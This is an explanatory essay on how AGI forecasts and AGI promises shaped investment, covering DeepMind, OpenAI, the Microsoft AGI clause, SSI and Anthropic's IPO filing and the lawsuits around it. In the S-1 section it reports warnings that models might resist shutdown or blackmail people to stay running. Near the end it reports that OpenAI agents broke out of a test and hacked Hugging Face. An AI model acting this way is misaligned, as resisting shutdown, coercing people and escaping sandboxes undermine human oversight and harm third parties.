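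Some LEAP questions also avoid naming a milestone and instead describe slow, moderate and rapid progress, which led to a different problem with wording. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that rapid progress best matched what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that predicting how the panel will vote is different from giving the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

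Readers can check what LEAP asked, but the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define the term. Lee asks how anyone will be able to score that prediction.

### Which date a funder hears

Articles report the HLMI date, which is earlier, much more often than the date for full automation. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. In the business press, PYMNTS also put the HLMI date in its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

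Adamczewski thinks that publishing two separate results lets readers choose the one that suits them. He would pool the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073, and preferably quote a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The range gives a much better idea of the uncertainty than a single date. But a pooled date doesn't correspond to any question the respondents were asked, and it hides that their answers depended on the wording.

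Suppose two people apply to the same foundation. One wants to study how to control advanced AI, and tells the board that researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The other wants to endow a college for skilled trades, and says that researchers did not expect even odds of automating every job until 2116. Both quote the same survey accurately, but the first would lead the board to conclude that it has about 20 years to prepare, and the second about 90. An applicant who knows both dates should give both, with the year of the survey and the two definitions.

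## How investors respond to promises of AGI

Unlike a foundation deciding whether to award a grant, an investor who hears an early date for advanced AI can hope to own part of what gets built. A promise that makes scientists uncomfortable might therefore still attract investment. Such promises raised very little money in 2010. By 2026, companies that said they were building AGI or superintelligence were raising billions of dollars at a time, although most of them had more to offer than a promise.

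### DeepMind's search for money

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, Hassabis recalled that their business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He explained that "by solve intelligence, we meant build AGI". Britain had few venture capitalists, and the ones he approached were "quite confused". The plan stated the goal in everyday words, so the abbreviation "AGI" cannot have been the only reason for their confusion.

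The fullest account of these years is Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoke to about 100 other people, according to *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* retells several of the book's stories about money, including one about an early backer, David Gammon. He would invest only if the founders came to his house and persuaded his wife, an artist, and his three sons, the youngest of whom was in middle school. The family voted unanimously in favour. Hassabis was grateful, but he later asked Mallaby to imagine a serious scientist pitching to a fourteen-year-old.

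DeepMind's founders met their first large investor at a gathering of people who already took AGI seriously. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the conference where he had hesitated before saying "AGI" on stage. There Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, according to the newsletter millicosm's *Book Review* of the biography. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so at a party at Thiel's house he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

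Chess got Hassabis a meeting, but the size of DeepMind's ambition evidently attracted its early investors. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, reports that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else agreed with it. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026) quotes from the book another early investor's description of the company's quest as "finding God's algorithm". These investors were few, and they negotiated hard. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, got nearly half of DeepMind in a deal that valued the whole company at roughly $5 million.

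DeepMind then had to show that something worked. Its researchers were trying to make a program learn Atari video games from only the pixels and the score. For months the program could not win a point at Pong, and Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. When the program began to win, he had a scientific result that he could also show to investors, many of whom had grown up with the games. By 2013 he had used that result to almost complete a $65 million funding round.

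Founders Fund then withdrew a promised $10 million, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll before Hassabis found replacement funding. Thiel had decided by late 2012 that the company was too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong reviewer understands the first complaint but finds the second bizarre for 2012. If the report is right, though, the same goal had become less attractive to Thiel because other investors were starting to like it.

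Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million to $650 million, according to published accounts. Larry Page, who ran Google, told Hassabis that he could spend his career building a company like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says the founders knew they were "sort of underselling" but wanted the computing power. He was also tired of justifying himself to investors. Within a few years, DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff, over a hundred times what Thiel had invested.

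Investors in 2010 had plenty of reasons to refuse DeepMind other than its promise of AGI, although this history fits the view that such promises used to put investors off. DeepMind had no product or results, and it was in London, while Thiel had never invested outside the United States. A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his plan was "just nonsense", and investors who relied on scientists' judgement would have heard similar opinions. The stories also come largely from Hassabis, and founders who are proved right tend to remember clearly the people who doubted them.

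### Money "in the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI offered investors unusual terms when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. It said it would focus on developing AI rather than selling products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. It also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any excess would go to its non-profit parent (OpenAI, 2019).

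In its operating agreement, OpenAI later advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The company added that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try.

The cap helps explain why people invested anyway. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and believes that OpenAI will either build AGI and pay the maximum $1 billion, or fail and pay nothing. The investment breaks even on average if the chance of success is 1%. An investor who wants 20% a year and expects to wait ten years needs an average return of about 6.2 times the stake (1.2 to the power of 10), so the chance of success has to be about 6%. An investor can therefore agree with a scientist who says that a company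 will almost certainly not build AGI in ten years, and still invest in it.

That arithmetic favours large promises, because a modest business could never pay 100 to 1. It works only for people who can afford to lose their whole stake many times over. A venture fund can, because it spreads its money over dozens of companies and expects most to fail. A university department that spends five years on the wrong idea has no similar range of other projects to offset the loss.

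The warning also had an ordinary legal use, because investors who have been told they may lose everything will find it harder to sue if they do. The warning does not seem to have deterred Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2025 Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. OpenAI had by then abandoned what it called its "complex capped-profit structure" (OpenAI, 2025) and become a public benefit corporation, which can make profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose.

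### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft was less relaxed about losing its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through successive announcements and points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter.

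In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information reported on in 2024. This is absurd as a definition of intelligence but sensible as a contract term, because it meant OpenAI could not cut its investors off until it had technology capable of paying them in full.

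The later versions moved the decision away from OpenAI and then removed it:

| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What happens to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | OpenAI's board | Its licences and other commercial terms end |
| 2023 agreement | The $100 billion profit test applies | Its rights end once the test is met |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | It keeps models and products through 2032, but loses exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research methods |
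| April 2026 | Nobody has to | Nothing changes |

Microsoft (2025) set out the third version, under which its rights to research methods would end in 2030 even if no panel had verified AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they dropped it two months later. Under the current terms described in Microsoft (2026), OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, which was previously exclusive.

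A rough calculation shows why Microsoft wanted this. Suppose its licence is worth the same amount in each of six years, and each year there is a 10% chance that OpenAI declares AGI and ends the licence. The licence then has a 90% chance of surviving one year, an 81% chance of surviving two and about a 53% chance of surviving all six. Over the six years, its expected value is about 30% lower than that of a licence that cannot end early. OpenAI would also decide when to declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared that it might do so too soon.

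The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft, an informed investor, therefore gave up something valuable to get the word "AGI" out of a contract, because it objected to having billions of dollars depend on when somebody else chose to use the term. It had no objection to AGI itself. It kept its stake, and the October 2025 agreement had freed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

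OpenAI could then use the term more freely. Brockman's remark to reporters about the "AGI era" in September 2026 would not have been a formal declaration of AGI under the old contract, but Microsoft's lawyers would have had good reason to examine it if he had made it a year earlier.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company describes itself on its website as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI is a more useful case than OpenAI because it had nothing to sell, so its investors cannot have been paying for existing revenue.

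Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. By the following February it was in talks at a valuation of $20 billion or more, and it still had no revenue (Reuters, *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*, 2025). In April, without a product, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion (OODA Loop, 2025), more than six times its valuation seven months earlier. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

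Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist put Nvidia's investment in SSI at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave a total of $7 billion and reported that a first product might be close.

Investors paid a great deal for stakes in SSI, which promises superintelligence and sells nothing, but the promise may not be what attracted them. Reuters named Sutskever's track record as one of the attractions, and OODA Loop described an appetite for start-ups led by prominent researchers. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It says it wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement, a much vaguer and gentler aim than superintelligence.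 So a famous founder could raise billions without SSI's promise, although SSI reached a higher valuation. Two companies are too few to show whether that difference comes from the goal, the founder or the month in which each raised its money.

Some of SSI's backers had a further motive. Alphabet and Nvidia invested in 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and in the same week Alphabet announced that its cloud business would sell SSI access to its AI chips. A supplier that invests in a customer may get part of the money back as sales, and it can profit from those sales even if the customer never builds what it promised.

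Singh also cites The Economist's count of "neolabs", new research companies started by AI researchers who left larger firms. Over two years, 29 of them raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code. Investors are willing to fund research without a product from founders other than Sutskever, but these founders are mostly people they already wanted to back.

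### The largest rounds of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, made up of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By March the total was $122 billion, and the company was valued at $852 billion. In November it collected the first $11 billion of a further round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

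Venture investors put $698.3 billion into companies in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. OpenAI ($132 billion) and Anthropic ($95 billion) together received about a third of it. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported these figures, which come from the research company CB Insights, in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

Anthropic raised almost three-quarters as much as OpenAI, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI. Investors evidently do not insist on the term, but they may still be paying for the same expectation, since what Amodei calls "powerful AI" is a similarly ambitious goal.

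Both companies also had customers. Prior (2026), writing in the Foreign Policy Journal about Microsoft's annual report, notes that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. That is more than the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the autumn of 2025. The $24.1 billion is revenue, not profit, and OpenAI can pay its suppliers partly with money from other investors. Still, it shows that OpenAI, which had once put off the question of products, was now doing business on a very large scale.

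OpenAI's first investors could reasonably bet on a small chance of success, but that reasoning is of little use at these prices. An investor who wants a return of 6.2 times the stake from a company worth $1.25 trillion needs its value to reach about $7.7 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. Buyers at such a price have to believe that very large profits are likely.

Investors seem to have had doubts. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as worries grew about the cost of AI data centres. It also delayed its stock market listing. Both changes came within about two months of Brockman's remark about the AGI era. The round might have gone worse without that remark, but it did not lead investors to offer whatever OpenAI asked.

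Most smaller companies did not benefit from this abundance of funding. AI companies received 2.8 times as much money in those nine months as they had a year earlier, but the number of deals fell by 21%. A few very large rounds pulled the average deal across all sectors up to $49.8 million, while the median was only $3.4 million. The National Law Review's *Q3 2026* reports that 27 companies took about a third of the money in the third quarter, and tells founders that in 2027 investors will want paying customers and a credible route to profit, not just a compelling idea.

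### How to measure what a name is worth

The cases so far don't separate investors' response to the label from their response to everything else about a company. Financial economists can do this with an event study, at least for companies whose shares trade every day. They measure how the share price changes when a company makes an announcement and subtract the change that would probably have happened anyway.

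They first use earlier months of trading to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. If *M* is the market's return on a given day, the expected return on the share is *a* + *b* × *M*, where *a* is its usual return on a day when the market does not move and *b* is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return, *R*, minus the expected one:

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*)

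Suppose a company announces a new name and its shares rise 9% on a day when the market rises 2%. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5, the expected return was 3% (1.5 × 2%) and the abnormal return is the remaining 6%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or spread slowly. They then average the totals over many companies, because unrelated good and bad news should roughly cancel out. They also check whether the average is larger than the shares' ordinary fluctuations could explain.

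Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau used this method in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001) to study 95 companies that changed their names to internet-style ones between June 1998 and July 1999, usually by adding ".com". Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares earned cumulative abnormal returns of about 74%. The effect was similar whether a company did all of its business online or hardly any, and the shares did not fall back while the researchers tracked them.

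The second finding matters most because it suggests that investors were responding to the name itself. If they had been reacting to news that a company was moving into a promising business, companies with real internet operations should have gained more than the others, but they did not. However, the companies chose when to change their names, presumably when they expected investors to respond well, and the study covers only the height of a boom.

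After internet shares crashed in 2000, some companies removed ".com" from their names. *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn* (2005), by Cooper, Rau and three colleagues, reports abnormal returns of about 64% for these companies over the sixty days around their announcements. The ".com" label had been valuable in 1999 but was now a liability, as "artificial intelligence" had become in the late 1980s.

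Names can attract new money as well as raise the price of existing shares. In *Changing Names with Style* (2005), Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Rau studied mutual funds that renamed themselves to match whichever investment style was doing well. These funds received about 28% more new money over the following year than expected. Their performance did not improve, and funds that kept their old holdings under the new name attracted about as much extra money as those that changed their holdings.

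### Labels in the AI market

Evidence about the label "AI" is less clear. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to what they sold. It also reported that AI start-ups raised between 15% and 50% more in their funding rounds than other software companies. Together, these findings suggest that some companies may have benefited from a label that did not fit them. But outsiders had often applied the label, and companies in fast-growing markets would have raised more whatever they were called. MMC Ventures did not compare companies that differed only in the label.

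*Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, ranked listed American companies by how many of their employees' tasks a language model could do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed shares in the least exposed by about 0.4% a day. The ranking depended on the work employees did, so a company could not raise its rank by talking about AI. Investors were responding, at least in part, to a product they could try for themselves.

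An event study on promises of AGI would be harder to run. OpenAI and SSI have no listed shares, so they have no daily share price to examine. Listed companies often discuss AI on earnings calls, but they announce their profits and forecasts on the same calls. When an analyst asked Jensen Huang about AGI on Nvidia's call in August 2026, investors were also learning how many chips Nvidia had sold. A researcher could compare companies that reported similar results but differed in how much they talked about AI, but managers probably talk about it more when they have progress to report.

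Regulators' cases give more direct evidence about false labels. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had said that it used clients' data to make its investment predictions smarter, but the SEC found that it did not have this ability. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties.

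In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York brought cases involving much more money. They accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers overseas made the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero.

If the accusation is right, investors put tens of millions of dollars into ordinary clerical work that they had mistaken for AI. The case is only weak evidence about promises of AGI, because Saniger allegedly lied about what his product was already doing, which an investigator can check by looking at who processed the orders. A founder who says that AGI will arrive in five years is making a forecast. To prove fraud, a prosecutor would normally need evidence that the founder did not believe the forecast or hid facts that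 contradicted it. Companies therefore run less legal risk by exaggerating the distant future than by exaggerating last month's results, which may help explain why critics see the promise of AGI as a convenient sales pitch.

### What else investors may have paid for

The history of DeepMind, OpenAI and SSI fits two explanations equally well. AGI may have gone from an embarrassment to an attraction, or investors may never have cared much about the word and paid for whatever evidence they could get. DeepMind raised little until its program could play Atari games. OpenAI's largest rounds came after it had hundreds of millions of users. SSI had no sales or published results, so the evidence investors had was Sutskever's involvement.

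An experiment supports the importance of founders. For *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws worked with AngelList, a website that connects start-ups with investors. They emailed investors about real start-ups that were raising money, and randomly varied whether each email included details of the founding team, the company's progress with customers and its existing backers. The average investor responded strongly to information about the team, but not to the other two. The experiment did not vary the size of a company's ambitions, but its result is a reason to be careful about attributing SSI's funding to its goal, since Sutskever might have raised the money anyway.

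The same method could test how a promise of AGI affects investors. A platform such as AngelList could send investors emails describing a start-up as building "software agents for accountants", and add in half of them that the founders see this as a step towards AGI. The emails would otherwise be identical, and the founders would have to hold that view. If fewer investors asked for a meeting after reading the version that mentions AGI, the promise would be making it harder for the company to raise money.

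The largest gap in the evidence is information about companies that nobody writes about. Suppose 100 founders promise AGI and five find investors, while another 100 offer something narrower and 20 do. The founders who promise AGI are then a quarter as likely to find investors. But if two of the five become as famous as DeepMind and none of the 20 do, people who learn about start-ups from biographies and news reports will probably conclude that investors prefer founders who promise AGI.

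Goertzel and others spent years trying to build general intelligence on small budgets, and nobody has published a list of the investors who turned them down. Venture firms could supply one, since they receive thousands of pitches, fund only a few, and in many cases keep the documents. A researcher with access to one firm's files from 2010 onwards could mark every pitch that mentioned AGI or human-level AI, match it with pitches that didn't from founders of similar experience, and count how many of each got a second meeting.

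## What warnings of catastrophe have cost and brought in

Founders who promise AGI want investors to imagine the profits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also spent years warning the public that the technology could go terribly wrong. When Anthropic prepared to go public in autumn 2026, it had to describe that danger in writing to prospective investors.

### The warnings in Anthropic's S-1

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC, the securities regulator, before it first sells shares to the American public. Risk factors, the things that could harm investors, take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer and listed its shares in June, gave them 38 of more than 250 pages.

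Many of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing could trouble any large technology company, such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or depending too heavily on a few customers. Others are much stranger. Advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack adequate safeguards. Models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also uses its models to help build new ones, so a flaw could pass from one generation to the next and be hard to find.

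In the same document, Anthropic says it expects AI to change every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

### Why a lawyer would include them anyway

SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration document misstated or left out a necessary material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court weighed both the probability and the size of an event to decide whether it was material, so a company can't safely ignore a catastrophe just because it is unlikely.

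If Anthropic had not warned of an AI catastrophe when it sold its shares at $83, and an incident had then halved their value, buyers could have claimed up to $41.50 on each of about 980 million shares, or roughly $41 billion. Anthropic could have reduced that by showing that something else caused part of the fall. If its lawyers saw even a 1% chance of losing that much, leaving out the warning had an expected cost of about $400 million. Including it cost very little, because anyone thinking of buying had probably already heard it from Amodei.

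Courts are also less likely to find a company's optimistic forecast misleading if the company printed specific warnings alongside it.

The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is being candid. Suppose that 99% of companies that feared a catastrophe would mention it in an S-1, and that 95% of companies that didn't fear one would mention it too. A reader who initially thought a company was equally likely to fear a catastrophe or not should put the chance that it does at only 51% after seeing the warning.

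The number of pages is not much more informative. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. SpaceX faced the same law and wrote far less, so Anthropic evidently had some choice about how much to write. But the page counts do not show how much of the difference comes from warnings of catastrophe and how much from risks involving customers, chips and data centres.

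Statements that no law required are better evidence of what Amodei believes. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The essay appeared six weeks before the S-1 became public, and it soon caused trouble for Anthropic.

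### Extinction as a business problem

Days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the company's lawyers would handle these statements in the offering documents.

The State of AI, a little-known news site, predicted that Anthropic's risk factors would discuss regulation, reputation and liability instead of extinction as such, because risk factors exist to tell investors how they might lose money. This is largely what happened. For example, Anthropic warned that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, and that this could adversely affect its business.

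Anthropic also attributed the gravest warning to others. It told investors that researchers and policymakers had warned of catastrophic consequences or a threat to humanity's existence, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. In 2025 Amodei, its chief executive, had estimated a one in four chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Someone who read only the passage about researchers and policymakers would not learn how worried Amodei was.

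Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi and takes the danger of extinction very seriously, thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. In his reading, Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and it also played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

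This criticism can go too far, since few ordinary companies tell investors that their product might blackmail someone, but Mowshowitz's reading fits the incentives. Lawyers want every danger listed and the people selling the shares want each one to sound manageable, so the section is likely to be long and flat in tone.

His most specific complaint, based on his reading of the S-1, is that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow its own progress unless the rest of the industry did too. Amodei seemed to promise more on the day the shares began trading, when he said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" in their safety. Investors still can't tell what that would cost them, because Anthropic would decide how much confidence is enough.

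### What speaking out has cost

Anthropic told investors that its public positions, its values and its executives' statements had already attracted criticism from "influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists what might follow, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic did not name Donald Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. The company said it expected to keep speaking about AI policy and supporting political groups.

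Anthropic's largest known losses of government business, however, followed a dispute over military use of its models. Amodei had refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). Any company that refused those uses could have had the same dispute, whether or not it warned of extinction, and could have avoided it by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

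The causes of another loss are less clear. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The department lifted the restrictions later that month. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune that investors should have expected the government to intervene when companies build something "powerful enough to scare people". Officials may have acted because of what the models could do, regardless of what Anthropic had said about them, but the company's warnings could still have made officials act sooner.

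Criticism can also change how a frank speaker talks. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Amodei answered with a statement that stressed the goals his company shared with the administration. He mentioned that its annual rate of revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, and said it would not take some risks even for money. 404 Media thought the statement was "clearly designed to calm investors". If so, Amodei had to use some of the public attention he gets to sound agreeable, a loss that does not appear in any accounts.

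### The money came anyway

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Some of that money arrived after the Pentagon dispute had begun. In March, Fortune (2026) spoke to six investors in Anthropic and found them divided. J.D. Russell of the investment firm Alpha Funds respected the company's positions but was disappointed that a matter of national security had become a public argument. Anthropic's latest valuation was $380 billion at the time and $965 billion by May.

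The public offering also went well. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, but on 18 November it set the price at $83. Investors ordered about six times the number of shares available, according to a PitchBook analyst cited in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). About half of the institutions that applied got nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever for an initial public offering, and a private sale raised another $26 billion.

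The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, while the Nasdaq 100 index fell about 2%. That rise is weak evidence about the warnings' effect, because new American shares have gained nearly a fifth on their first day on average since 1980, according to Ritter's figures. Investors also knew about the warnings when they placed their orders, so the offer price already reflected any effect.

Buyers accepted other drawbacks. Anthropic advised them not to think of their investment in "purely transactional terms", much as OpenAI had earlier advised treating an investment as something like a donation. The founders and a trust keep nearly all the control. But the company had $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Growth like that would make any reluctance caused by the warnings very hard to detect.

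Talk of extinction also should not put investors off one company in particular, because extinction would wipe out the value of every investment. Suppose an investor has $100 and can buy either Anthropic shares worth $130 in a year or a broad fund worth $110. She then learns that there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone first. Both expected values fall by a tenth, to $117 and $99, so Anthropic is still the better purchase. Mowshowitz makes the same point by observing that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

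A smaller catastrophe would be different. If one of Anthropic's models helped somebody shut down a country's hospitals, the fund might lose a little while Anthropic went bankrupt. A selfish investor should therefore worry more about the pages on liability and insurance than about the end of humanity. (An investor who cares about other people may refuse to pay for the danger at any price, but somebody else can buy the shares.)

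OpenAI's experience suggests that investors and companies respond more to incidents than to forecasts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sam Altman then postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, probably until 2027.

### Lawsuits over what leaders said

Amodei's essay led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave customers with less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that much of their case rests on the events of 12 September, when Amodei made his proposals and Altman, Elon Musk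 and Demis Hassabis each publicly supported them. The plaintiffs also cited a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

American antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself but restricts agreements between competitors. The plaintiffs accept this distinction, and do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They will have difficulty proving that there was an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than evidence of rivals behaving alike, since rivals often have the same reasons to do something. Four executives might publicly endorse an idea on the same day because they made a deal, or only because they all think it is right.

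Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked in his essay for a narrow government waiver to cover safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley had already said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

The subscribers were suing over the proposal to slow down together, and they would have had no case over the warning alone. Their lead lawyer repeated the warning, saying that AI "could kill us all" if private companies controlled safety through agreements among themselves.

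Another lawsuit uses the warnings as evidence. On 12 November Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building or releasing anything more capable than their current best models. They cite comments by company leaders, including Amodei and Musk, about AI's potential to destroy civilisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The plaintiffs argue that the companies admit the danger but have no realistic plan to prevent it.

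The non-profits are suing under a California law that allows courts to order companies to stop unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is probably why the non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work. They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community's health or comfort.

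The non-profits in this case also cited Anthropic's disclosures to investors. Anthropic had told the SEC that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and the non-profits cited a version of the document filed only two days before they sued, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. A risk disclosure that protects a company from shareholder lawsuits can therefore help others sue it.

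Old remarks can resurface too. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an opinion piece reprinted by Today Headline, describes a federal suit by a resident of Hawaii who wanted to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI proved it had adequate safeguards. The piece quotes Altman as saying in June 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", with some great companies along the way. Altman was probably joking, as the author concedes.

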